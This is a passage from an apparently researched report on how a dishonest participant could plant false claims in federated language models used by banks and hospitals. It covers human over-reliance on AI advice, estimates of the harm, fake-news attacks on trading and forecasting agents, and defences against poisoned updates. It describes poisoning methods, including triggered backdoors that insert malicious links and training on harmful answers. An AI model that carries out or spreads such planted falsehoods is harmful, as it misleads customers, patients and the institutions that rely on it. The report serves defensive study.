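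Planted facts may be harder to resist than faulty reasoning, because a reader can't work out a fact by thinking harder. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their AI system almost always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any question. The third of their five experiments, with 812 participants, gave the following results when no money was at stake.

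| | Without AI advice | With wrong AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 |

Some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When AI advice was available, these stakes raised correct answers from 10% to 17%, but people with the same stakes and no advice got 33% right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

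A model's correct answers also make a planted claim more believable. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some participants discussed four questions with an AI assistant that was right every time, and learned the correct answer after each one. The assistant then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth question and persuaded 96% of them. Only 24 people were in this group, and they had felt unsure about the fifth question, so the figure is probably near the high end of what could be expected. Still, their situation resembles that of a nurse or loan officer who has found the shared model reliable for months.

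People learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, but only when they found out the right answers. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, such an assistant persuaded people 21% of the time with this feedback and 48% without it. They point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice often comes late, and that many other things affect how the advice turns out. Participants who noticed the errors were also poor at judging whether the assistant was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them.

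Professional training gives only partial protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which NEJM Clinician says about 70% of them did. Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, while those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the faulty ones was about twice the overall gap of 11.6 percentage points. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time when an AI label was wrong, and members of the public were wrong 75.5% of the time.

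People who have the means to check an answer do not always check it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still accepted wrong answers, and some used the chatbot itself to verify what they had read. A model with a planted claim would probably repeat it if asked again. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Links to sources did better, probably because they make checking easier.

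Even the best of these experiments differ greatly from real decisions. The doctors diagnosed fictitious patients, and the participants who played for money risked ten cents at a time. Higher stakes should make people more careful. According to PsyPost, in the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, a 20-cent bonus with immediate feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Several people may also review a loan or a prescription and apply a set of rules to it. But the participants had nothing else to do, whereas a busy clerk might check less.

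### Putting numbers on the harm

The following example is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose that ten banks put their shared model into their customer apps, and a dishonest participant has made it tell customers that a certain investment fund has no exit fee. In fact the fund charges one. The expected loss over a year is

loss = questions × rate of false answers × rate of acting × loss per act

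The rate of acting should include only customers who would not have bought the fund if they had known about the fee. With 100,000 questions about the fund, false answers to 80% of them, 10% of the misled customers acting, and £100 lost each time, the total loss is £800,000. The last column of the table shows how that total changes when one factor moves between its low and high values and the others stay at their middle values.

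| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the fund | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | £400,000 to £1.6 million |
| Rate of false answers | 50% | 80% | 100% | £500,000 to £1 million |
| Rate of acting | 1% | 10% | 40% | £80,000 to £3.2 million |
| Loss per act | £50 | £100 | £200 | £400,000 to £1.6 million |

The rate of acting is the least known of the four. The banks could count the questions in their records. Once they suspected the claim, they could measure the rate of false answers by asking the model the question a few hundred times, and estimate the loss per act from the fee and the usual size of an investment. But they would have no record of why a customer bought the fund. The high value of 40% is close to the rate at which participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment adopted the chatbot's answer to a puzzle when it was wrong. The low value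 of 1% is a guess that allows for customers who ask out of curiosity, read the fund's own documents or would have bought it anyway.

Surveys don't narrow the range much. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025 and found that about one in six always or often relied on AI for financial advice. This is weak evidence of how many would act on a particular answer, but it does suggest that wrong figures matter. Wrong figures also appear without any attacker. In a separate test, Which? found that ChatGPT gave £85,000 as the limit on protected bank deposits, although the limit had risen to £120,000.

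The loss is £12,500 with all four factors at their low values and £16 million with all four at their high values, so the estimate is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting a loss. For other claims, the loss per act could be just as uncertain, since a wrong drug dose might do nothing or might kill someone. If a program acts on the model's answers with no person in between, the rate of acting has to come from experiments like Guess the Capital, where the false choice gained between 1.7 and 14.4 percentage points.

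### One user, many users and the true source

The formula treats each customer's loss separately, so it fits harm to individual users best. A loss of £800,000 spread over 8,000 customers is £100 each, which the banks could refund. But the same average could include one customer who put their life's savings into the fund and needed the money back at once.

When many people make the same mistake at the same time, their errors add up instead of mostly cancelling out. Suppose 1,000 investors each misjudge a holding by £100. If their errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the total is typically off by about £3,200. If they all consult one model that overstates each holding by £100, the total is off by £100,000. A market or a lender exposed to all of them is then worse off, even though each investor's error is still £100.

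Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, give more than 2 billion users a single answer in place of a list of sources to compare, according to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). In a field experiment with 1,065 people, reported by PPC Land, showing these summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8%, so fewer users read anything that might contradict them. Assuming about 90% accuracy and five trillion searches a year, Popular Science calculated that the summaries contain tens of millions of questionable answers an hour. Those errors are spread over many subjects and many will have no common effect, whereas a planted claim would produce far fewer wrong answers, all wrong in the same direction.

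A false answer can also damage a source that was right. Researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that users often treat a familiar name in a citation as proof, without opening the link. If the model attributes a false dose to a real medical guideline, the guideline's name makes the dose more credible, and users may later blame the guideline for the error. In BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, according to the 2025 report on AI assistants and news by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Press Gazette reports that 35% in the same research instinctively held the news source responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

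These are people's predictions about their own attitudes, and their behaviour might change less. But this harm can occur even if nobody acts on the false claim. A doctor who spots the wrong dose and assumes the guideline contains it may later hesitate to follow the guideline's correct advice, even after the hospital has replaced the model.

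## Who is exposed, in finance and elsewhere

A false claim in a federated language model can hurt people only once the model is in use, and the public evidence so far is mostly of trials. Banks already use language models, and some have trained a shared model without pooling their data. The projects that train language models this way are benchmarks, which compare models and training methods. The risk to bank customers is therefore mostly in the future, although several of the conditions for it already exist.

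### Trials, benchmarks and working systems

Project Aikya comes closest to a working federation of banks. J.P. Morgan ran it with the banks BNY and RBC, the security company DeepTempo and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each bank trained a fraud detector on its own data and shared only encrypted updates. The resulting detector outperformed those trained on a single bank's data and nearly matched one trained on pooled data. It also got better at recognising patterns such as location-based fraud, which may be too rare at any one bank to learn from that bank's data alone.

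The project was a proof of concept, and its detector is not a language model. It flags transactions that look fraudulent and doesn't generate text, so it couldn't spread a false claim, such as that a failing company is sound. A dishonest bank might train it to overlook certain payments, which would be serious. The project is still somewhat relevant to language models because it shows that competing banks will train a model together. The detector also converged within a few rounds, which is another sign that an intruder might not have to stay hidden for long.

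Research on attacks in finance has concentrated on the same kind of model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 types, from false labels in training data to deepfakes that get past identity checks. Three of the types involve corrupt updates in a federation, which skew the model a little more each round, change a few influential parameters, or plant a trigger. All three target models that assess credit or look for fraud or money laundering. A bank that planned its defences from this list would prepare for missed fraud and bad loans, but might never think to test what its language model says about whether a particular borrower is solvent.

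Federated language models for finance exist as competition entries. Flower's *Finance LLM Leaderboard* ranks 14 of them, mainly by how well they tell good financial news from bad. The leader, a version of Qwen2.5-7B from January 2026, averages 84.6% on three tests, compared with 54.8% for the better of two baseline models. Several entrants are individuals, so the scores don't come from groups of banks. *FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider competition, which covers 26 models and extends to medicine, coding and general language.

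In FinLoRA's *Results on Federated LoRA*, researchers divided financial text datasets among four participants and averaged their updates. Training with all the data in one place raised a Llama model's accuracy from 68.7% to 89.1% on one dataset and from 46.6% to 88.1% on another. Federated training also improved accuracy substantially, but by less. Sherpa.ai (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, reports a smaller gap between the two methods in both medicine and finance. The company, which sells a federated-learning platform, used public test sets that it split unevenly to imitate different institutions.

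The financial tests in all these benchmarks mostly require a model to label a text as good or bad news. A model that gives only labels has little opportunity to state a planted claim, but the claim could still distort its labels. For example, a model that had learned the false claim that a company was insolvent might label neutral news about it as bad. ShadeEdit planted no financial claims, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

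### Taiwan's joint model

Sixteen financial institutions in Taiwan are building a language model together, according to Retail Banker International. CTBC Financial Holding leads the work, and the country's financial regulator supervises it. They chose an open-source base model that does not come from a Chinese platform. The training material includes regulations and a government database that reflects local language and culture. The estimated cost is T$40 million to T$70 million (about $1.3 million to $2.3 million), a small sum for sixteen institutions. They planned to finish the model by the end of 2026 and to add an agent for complex financial work and customer service in early 2027.

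Retail Banker International does not say whether the institutions will gather their data in one place or use federated training. GDELT Cloud's *Taiwan banks develop local AI to reduce reliance on foreign tech* (2026) describes them as pooling data, money and technical staff. This suggests ordinary training, but the article is a machine-written news summary, which is weak evidence, and its wording may be imprecise. The Taiwanese news site cnyes reports that E.SUN, a member of the same alliance, is preparing a closed "clean room" where institutions could combine data after removing anything personal, though this plan may be unrelated to the language model. Pooled training looks more likely, because the banks do not need to keep government rules and language data secret from one another.

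If the data do end up in one place, the lead institution could in principle read all of it and find a planted falsehood. But no updates from honest participants would dilute the falsehood, and one employee who prepared the training text would have as much control over it as Tian and Rizoiu had in their experiments. The customers of all sixteen institutions could then get the same false answer, as with a federated model. Much of the exposure therefore comes from many institutions sharing one model, however they train it.

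### Private data and models run in-house

Banks have good reasons to consider federated training. Sherpa.ai lists privacy, regulation and organisational barriers as obstacles to pooling data, and all three apply to bank records such as customer communications. But banks can sometimes use synthetic data instead. Cathay Financial Holdings (2026), another Taiwanese group, fine-tuned small open models on wholly synthetic data to recognise what a customer is asking for, and reported that the result came close to leading closed models. That task was narrow, and synthetic data would be less useful for learning how real borrowers default. In some places federated training wouldn't be enough either, because it keeps records inside the bank but still trains on them, which the rules may forbid. Chen Guowang (2026), head of a banking research institute at the Chinese financial site JRJ, writes in *全球金融大模型应用、存在问题及对中国的借鉴*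 ("Large financial models worldwide, their problems and the lessons for China") that Chinese rules bar customers' identity, card, phone and credit details from the training of generative models.

Banks already use open-weight models. By the end of June 2026, China CITIC Bank was using AI in more than 1,900 services and running DeepSeek V4 and GLM5 on private installations, according to *AI 提速进行时，中信银行重构手机银行服务逻辑* ("As AI speeds up, CITIC Bank rethinks its mobile banking"; JRJ, 2026). The bank wants to use AI in every business decision within two years. Chen Guowang says over half of Chinese banks have adopted large models, but that figure covers every kind of use, not just banks running open models themselves.

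Western banks are hearing similar advice. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) reports on a London meeting of about 50 executives and specialists, held in June 2026 by FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance. Carter and Ellison urge banks to run open models locally when testing and repairing their software, because code sent to a commercial cloud service might leak. This advice is more about programmers' work than about answering customers' questions. Participants also complained that employees without technical training were running unvetted open models on their own machines, where the bank's technical staff couldn't see them.

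Members of a federation must be able to change the model's parameters, which is one reason the growth of open-weight models in banking matters here. Mistakes are also slower to correct in models run in-house than in a cloud model, which the provider can fix for every customer at once.

The projects and systems described so far differ a good deal in how near they are to real users.

| Project | What it trains or runs | Who takes part | Status |
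|---|---|---|---|
| Project Aikya | Federated fraud detector | Three banks and two technology companies | Finished trial |
| Flower's leaderboard | Federated language models for finance | Competing teams and individuals | Benchmark |
| FinLoRA | Federated language model for finance | Four participants with divided test data | Benchmark |
| Sherpa.ai's study | Federated language models for medicine and finance | Simulated institutions | Benchmark |
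| Taiwan's joint model | Language model for finance, probably with pooled data | 16 institutions | Due by the end of 2026 |
| CITIC Bank's models | Open-weight language models on private installations | One bank | In service |

Nothing on this short list is a live federated language model, but a consortium could be running one without announcing it.

### Facts that change daily

A company's debts, a fund's fees and a central bank's interest rate can all change after a model's training data ends. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false claims about events after that point were among the hardest to dislodge or detect, which makes finance a convenient field for planting them.

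But bank staff know that a model's knowledge goes out of date, and a well-designed service gives the model current documents along with each question. A model with a planted interest rate would probably use today's published rate instead, just as the model that Tian and Rizoiu tested dropped a planted bushfire story when they supplied a correction. False claims are most likely to persist when they concern things that the service doesn't look up or that nobody publishes, such as the finances of a small private company.

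Speed matters as well, since someone who has bet against a company's shares needs the false claim to last only a few days.

### False news in trading and forecasting

Recent experiments show how easily a falsehood can change a simulated trade or a forecast. In all of them, the falsehood is in text the system reads as it works, such as a headline or a news article, and nobody tampers with the training. The experiments are therefore evidence about what happens once a financial system has taken in something false, but they don't test how hard it is to inject a falsehood through federated fine-tuning.

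In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading program that combines a price forecast with a language model's reading of the headlines. They ran it on 14 months of past data for ten stocks. In each run, an attacker altered the headlines about one stock on a single day, and the researchers repeated this for each stock and each day with news. In one version, the attacker replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the model no longer recognised the company. In the other, the attacker added the words "losses and layoffs" as text that the model reads but a person can't see.

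Without an attack, the program gained 19.2% over 14 months. The letter trick lowered that return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and the hidden words by 3.18, and the worst single day lowered it by 17.7 points with either method. On a $1 million portfolio, 3.67 points is $36,700. The paper's results present these figures as totals for the 14 months, although its summary describes them as annual returns. Because the program still made money, its owners might not have noticed anything wrong.

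These are large losses for one day of altered headlines. Each changed trade affects what the program can buy afterwards, so a small early difference can grow. The difference can also favour the owner, and in the best case an attack raised the return by 4.58 points. Part of the average loss may arise because the undisturbed run happened to do well, so almost any disturbance would tend to lower the return. Rizvani and colleagues did not test this by comparing the attacks with harmless random changes.

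The choice of language model made a great difference to the letter trick.

| Model | Headlines matched to the right company, before | After | Average change in return, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 4.5 points |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 2.0 points |
| O3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 0.5 points |

FinBERT and FinGPT, two models adapted to finance, did much worse than O3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Specialised training had made them slightly more profitable in normal conditions but far easier to fool, so a bank that chose its model by returns alone would have picked one that was easier to fool.

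Better reasoning gives much less protection against a plausible lie. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about stocks. For each question they had another model write one news report of an invented event, with no price figures or forecast. Adding this article to the documents the forecasting model read reversed 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. When they reran the question without the article, 17% reversed. A genuine article in the same position changed the decision 22% of the time, compared with 64% for the invented one, so the effect came mostly from the false content.

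Outside the laboratory, a system has to find the fake article before it can be misled by it. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search a fixed archive that contained the article. They compared both with a simple system that searches once.

| System | Runs that found the fake article | Opposing stock forecasts reversed after the system's own search | Reversed when researchers supplied the article |
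|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17% | 33% | 80% |
| AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 88% | 33% | 54% |
| Grok system, rebuilt | 90% | 41% | 93% |

The middle column of reversals is the most realistic, and its figures are far below 82%. Some of those reversals are due to chance, since about 20% of opposing forecasts reversed even when the single-search system had not found the article. The rebuilt systems did worse on political questions, reversing 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts after their own searches. Searching widely makes these systems good forecasters, but it also makes them very likely to find the fake article.

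Zhang and Stadie also asked four of the models whether each article was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine articles, because they could not check events after their training. Average accuracy did not reveal the attack either, because the attack made forecasts more accurate when the attacker's chosen direction happened to be right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

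In two other experiments, false news often, but not always, changed what a trading agent did, though no real money was at stake. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports an experiment in which 69% of the fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), fabricated news succeeded against an agent 62% of the time on average, over 10,000 simulated decisions about 15 stocks. The invented events included the overnight arrest of a chief executive. The experiments used different agents and definitions of success, so their rates are not directly comparable.

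An attacker could also mislead a model by publishing one article, which is easier than joining a federation of banks. This weakens the case that finance should fear planted claims in particular. A planted claim does have some advantages for the attacker, since the system doesn't have to search for it and there is no article for a journalist to expose or a publisher to withdraw. But one new article can make the models abandon their own forecasts, so a true report found in a search would probably make them abandon a planted claim too.

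Many people in the industry take the wider danger seriously. Rizvani and colleagues asked 27 financial technology practitioners whether manipulated news could realistically lead an AI system into a wrong trade, and 24 said this was somewhat or very realistic. They approached people individually and only about a third replied, so the respondents may have been more worried than their colleagues.

### What each group receives, can check and could lose

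If banks deploy a federated model, the risks will differ greatly from person to person, and the people with the most to lose will rarely be the ones best able to inspect it.

| Group | What they receive | What they can inspect | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest members | The shared model in each round they join, and the finished one | Its answers and their own data, but nobody else's data | Refunds, penalties and the cost of the project |
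| Their staff | Answers in a tool at work | The answers and the bank's own records | Money on a bad loan, and their standing |
| Their customers | Answers in an app, or advice from staff | The answers and published documents | Savings, or a fair price |
| People who download a released model | A full copy | Every parameter and any number of answers, but no training data | Money, with little chance of getting it back |
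| Makers of derived models | The same full copy | The same, and the effect of their own changes | Customers, and the cost of replacing a product |
| People the false claim is about | Nothing | Nothing, unless they can use the model | Credit, business and reputation |

An honest bank joins because it has little data on some subjects, and those are the subjects on which it is least able to recognise a false answer from the shared model. Suppose the model falsely states that a certain manufacturer has paid off its debts. The bank that lends to the manufacturer would know the statement was false, but the other nine have no record of the loans and might welcome the answer as new information.

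The bank will probably also bear the first costs. Chen Guowang describes an unnamed institution whose chatbot wrongly promised customers a guaranteed return on deposits. The regulator intervened, and the institution paid the difference. No attacker was involved in that case, but customers who relied on a planted promise would have the same complaint, and blaming another member of the consortium would hardly satisfy them.

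Bank employees can pass a false answer on to people who never see the model. Morgan Stanley has given about 16,000 financial advisers an assistant that uses GPT-4, according to Chen Guowang. GPT-4 is a closed commercial model that no federation trained, but the number gives an idea of the scale. If each adviser repeated one wrong statement to five clients, 80,000 people would hear it from someone they had reason to trust. Unlike customers, advisers can look things up in the firm's own research, but Chen Guowang observes that front-line staff commonly rely too much on AI and check its output too little.

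Customers know less about the model than anyone else who uses it, because an app is unlikely to show which model produced an answer, let alone which institutions trained it. Their best check is an official document, such as a fund's published list of fees. Unlike people who downloaded the model for free, they can complain to a bank and may get a refund.

A downloader has less help but can inspect more, because anyone with the released model and its public base can subtract one from the other and see exactly which parameters the federation changed. Those changes can't be read as claims, so the downloader still has to guess what to ask the model. A banking consortium may never publish its model, because it would worry about what the parameters reveal about its customers. In finance, the more likely downloaders are the employees Carter and Ellison describe, who run models that nobody at the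 bank has vetted.

Companies that build on a released model can spread the claim to people who have never heard of the federation. A software firm might adapt the model to handle loan applications and sell the result to fifty small lenders. The experiments on later training suggest that the claim could survive compression or light training on the firm's own examples. If the consortium found the falsehood and warned its members, the warning might not reach the firm and would be even less likely to reach the lenders. The firm can test its own product, but it will naturally test what it changed, which does not include the model's information about a particular borrower.

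The people a false claim is about are in the worst position, because it can harm them even if they never use the model. A company that a model wrongly describes as insolvent knows only that a bank has refused it a loan. Normally it could try another bank, whose mistakes would have little to do with the first's. If three banks would each wrongly refuse it 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three would refuse it once in 8,000 cases. If the banks instead share a model with the false claim, and each independently acts on the claim 40% of the time, all three would refuse it about once in 16 cases. These figures are invented, but they show how a shared model removes much of the protection that a choice of lenders usually gives.

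Large companies have some defence, since they employ people to monitor what others publish about them and could query any publicly available model. Small firms and private individuals usually can't do this. None of them can query a bank's internal tool, so even a company that suspected a false claim would have to persuade the bank to look for it.

### How medicine compares

The direct evidence is somewhat stronger for medicine than for finance, because ShadeEdit's apple-seed claim was medical. As in finance, Gao and colleagues' and Sherpa.ai's federated medical models are benchmarks. Sherpa.ai's medical tests are exam questions with a fixed set of answers, which are very different from a conversation with a patient.

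Medical facts generally change more slowly than financial ones. The usual dose of a common drug appears in many texts, so a model has probably learned it already, and the honest hospitals' data may well repeat it. Both should make a false dose harder to plant than a false statement about last month's profits. Facts about rare diseases and new drugs have less of this protection. Slow change also makes a false claim more likely to persist once planted, because no daily feed of new figures will correct it.

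The motives differ too, because someone selling a false cure has to wait for patients to buy it and so gains more slowly than someone betting on a share price. The seller can still make money, as the clinic advertisements in Zhu and colleagues' experiment illustrate.

The greatest difference is that a wrong dose can cause an injury that can't be undone, whereas a bank can refund a hidden fee. A doctor or pharmacist may check the model's answer before it affects the patient, but the trial in Pakistan found that even doctors trained in AI did worse when the AI's suggestions contained errors. Patients may also not know that their doctor consulted the model, and so have no reason to question its answer.

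## Defences during training

Patients and bank customers can do little to check a shared model, so it matters whether the coordinator can keep false claims out of it. The coordinator can't read the members' data, so most defences involve checking the updates members send for problems. A few involve cleaning the data before training or correcting the model afterwards.

### Limits on weight and size

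A coordinator can start by limiting any one member's influence. The usual average weights each member by the amount of data it reports, which the coordinator normally can't check. Equal weights, or a cap on weights, would stop a member from gaining influence by overstating its data. But a large hospital would then have less influence than the amount of data it holds would justify.

The coordinator can also limit the size of an update. An update is a long list of numbers, and its norm, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a limit of c, the coordinator replaces each update Δ with

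Δ × min(1, c / ‖Δ‖)

With a norm limit of 1, an update with a norm of 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one with a norm of 0.8 passes unchanged. This cap takes little computation and worked well in the phone federations that Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated, although a limit set too low slows the honest members' training. The cap does not stop an update within the limit, even if that update teaches the model a false fact.

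### How the median and similar rules work

Other rules compare the updates with one another. In the earlier example of five banks and a single parameter, suppose the four honest banks again return changes of +0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.02, but the dishonest one now returns +5.00. The plain average is about +1.01, some fifty times the largest change from an honest bank. The median is +0.02, and would be the same if the dishonest bank had sent +500. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about +0.017.

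Multi-Krum compares whole updates. It scores each one by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of dishonest participants, which the coordinator has to guess in advance. With n = 5 and f = 1, it uses two neighbours. A bank that sent +0.02 scores 0.0001, while the bank that sent +5.00 scores almost 50. The coordinator then averages the updates with the lowest scores, in this example four of them.

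A false claim may not produce an extreme value if the honest banks have no data on its subject, because their updates then scatter around zero for unrelated reasons. The last column of the table shows the results when the honest banks return −0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.02, and the dishonest bank returns +0.02.

| Rule | Change when the dishonest bank sends +5.00 | Change when it sends +0.02 and the others are scattered |
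|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the honest banks alone | +0.010 | 0 |
| Plain average of all five | +1.008 | +0.004 |
| Cap of 0.05 on each update | +0.018 | +0.004 |
| Median | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.017 | +0.007 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | +0.010 | +0.010 |

In the second case, the median moves the parameter further than the plain average does. Multi-Krum discards the honest bank's update of −0.02, which is furthest from the others, and keeps the dishonest bank's update. If this happened for 20 rounds, the parameter would move by 0.20 under the median and 0.08 under plain averaging. This is only an illustration, because real updates contain millions of numbers and the scatter changes every round, but it suggests one reason why ShadeEdit got its claim past seven protective rules. Those rules are the only defences in this section with a published test on a false claim that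 needs no trigger.

These defences also disadvantage honest members, because they tend to discard updates from a hospital with unusual patients. The other members may have wanted a federation in order to learn from that hospital's data.

### Retraining the model afterwards

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that repairs the model without trying to find the dishonest participants. The researchers simulated ten participants training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 rounds, with three participants chosen at random for each round. Seven trained on ordinary conversations from the LMSYS-Chat or WildChat collections, and the other three trained on harmful questions with helpful answers. The researchers then sent the model harmful requests and used another model to judge whether its answers were safe.

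| Share of answers judged safe | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 43.3% |
| Attack, plain average | 26.0% | 12.3% |
| Attack, best of six robust rules | 27.9% | 14.0% |
| Retrained on existing safe examples | 44.2% | 17.5% |
| Retrained on examples from an outside model | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| Retrained on examples the model wrote itself | 72.9% | 57.7% |

The six rules included the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, the original form of Multi-Krum. According to the paper's summary, they helped by at most four percentage points, but its results include larger gains. In one setting, a rule called DnC raised safety from 30.6% to 45.6% on a simpler test that looks for set phrases. Still, no rule came close to undoing the attack.

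Ye and colleagues think the rules failed because honest and dishonest members were teaching the model nearly the same thing. Both trained it to explain in detail how to make something, such as a sandwich for an honest member or a bomb for a dishonest one. When the researchers compared the updates in round 100 of a test with four dishonest members, the dishonest members' updates did not stand out as a group, and Krum gave no weight to two honest members.

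The coordinator repairs the shared model once, after the last round. It has a language model write harmful questions with refusals and ordinary questions with helpful answers, then trains the shared model on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps. In the WildChat test, the model's helpfulness score fell only from 4.54 to 4.33 out of 10. The repair also worked with 50 and 100 participants when 30% of them were dishonest.

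This is an impressive result for unsafe answers, but Ye and colleagues did not test false facts, and there is good reason to expect a weaker result for them. Refusing harmful requests is a general habit, so a model trained on some examples can learn to refuse other harmful requests too. Facts don't carry over in this way. Training on what vaccines really contain would not remove a false claim about apple seeds, so the coordinator would first have to know which claim to correct. Tian and Rizoiu found that even after retraining on the right facts, a model can still lead a program to make wrong choices.

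Retraining also lets the coordinator change the model after the members have finished with it, which is when the dishonest coordinator described by Zhu and colleagues attacked. Members who agree to retraining would be wise to ask for the training examples and keep a copy of the model from before retraining.

### A classifier for updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, went back to the updates and trained a classifier to recognise dishonest ones. Before the federation starts, the coordinator simulates honest and dishonest participants and collects labelled examples of their updates. It uses only the changes to the adapter's B matrices in the model's first layer. It scales them to a norm of 1, so that only their direction matters, and calls the result x. The classifier then calculates

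s = σ(a · x + c)

Here a and c are numbers it learned from the examples, and σ turns the total into a probability that the update is dishonest. During training, the coordinator gives less weight to participants with suspicious updates and skips a round if nearly everyone in it looks suspicious.

The researchers used a federation similar to that of Ye and colleagues, with the same kinds of unsafe answers, and tested three versions of the defence. The first examines each step of a participant's training, and the second examines only the finished update. In the third, each participant also trains a "shadow" adapter, which is used only for inspection and never enters the shared model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three in ten participants dishonest, the phrase-matching test gave these results on LMSYS-Chat.

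| Defence | Safe answers | Training time | Processor memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 90.8% | – | – |
| Plain average | 51.7% | 2 h 35 min | 20.6 GB |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | – | – |
| LASA, the best of seven robust rules | 61.7% | – | – |
| Safe-FedLLM, each step | 88.9% | 2 h 40 min | 20.6 GB |
| Safe-FedLLM, finished update | 84.4% | 2 h 40 min | 20.6 GB |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow adapter | 91.9% | 2 h 40 min | 41.2 GB |

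The shadow version still achieved 94.0% when half the participants were dishonest. However, it doubles the memory needed and works only if each participant trains both adapters on the same data, which the coordinator cannot verify.

These results seem to contradict Ye and colleagues, who could see no difference between honest and dishonest updates. The most likely explanation is that the classifier learned from updates labelled honest or dishonest. Two groups of updates can look mixed overall and still differ in one direction, which a classifier can find with the help of labels.

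The main doubt about the method is whether the classifier would catch attacks unlike those it was trained on. Tao and colleagues trained it on examples from the same collections of unsafe answers that the attackers used, though not on the same examples, and did not test it on planted facts. To catch planted facts, a coordinator would need to train it on updates made from many false claims, which might have little in common. Even if the classifier learned to detect a member repeating one statement, it would probably also flag a hospital repeating true and important news about a drug.

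Tao and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The participants' adapters must start from the same random numbers as the ones used to train the classifier. A classifier made for one base model may work poorly on another. The classifier also becomes less reliable as the shared model changes, so the first two versions stop reassessing participants after round 20 and keep their weights fixed. These versions would therefore miss an intruder who broke into an honest bank in round 30.

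### Cleaning the data first

A falsehood can also enter a federation when every member is honest. Hospitals and banks may collect text from customers, contractors or public sites, and any of these sources could supply planted examples. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for this case, *ProtegoFed*, which has the members clean their own data before training starts.

Each member calculates how learning from each of its examples alone would change a small part of the adapter in the last layer. It then splits each change into low and high frequencies, as audio software does with sound. Planted examples tend to have different frequencies from the rest, because they connect many different questions to one fixed answer, a pattern the model learns unusually quickly.

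The member then sorts its examples into groups and sends the coordinator the average of the largest group. The coordinator compares the averages from all the members, discards the outliers, and sends back one overall average. Each member sorts its examples again with this average included, and keeps only the group that contains it. The second sorting helps members whose data is mostly bad. In one test, where 60% of the members had more planted examples than clean ones, the method found 99% of the planted examples with the coordinator's help and 11% without it.

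In the main experiments, planted examples made up 10% of the data held by each of the 25 members. ProtegoFed found 92 to 100% of the planted examples and reduced the attack's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean mostly failed, with the attack's success rate often above 90%. Every member's update carried the same fault, so no member looked unusual.

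The cleaning took about 13 seconds, and the whole run still finished sooner than an unprotected one. The method also removes some clean examples. In the hardest case, the published scores imply that about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. On data with no planted examples, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

All four attacks used triggers, and the planted answer told users to click on a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues did not test a false claim without a trigger. The apple-seed claim paired 20 wordings of a question with one answer, so it might leave a similar mark. But a true fact repeated in 20 wordings would leave that mark too, and members would then delete the fact. The coordinator also cannot make a dishonest member clean its data, so Zhao and colleagues recommend combining the method with a filter on updates.

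### Members that agree too much

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, built such a filter on an unusual signal. Most filters look for an update that differs from the others. FedGraph looks for updates that are too much alike, since participants working towards the same hidden goal should send similar ones, while honest participants with different data should not. It measures how alike two updates are by their directions:

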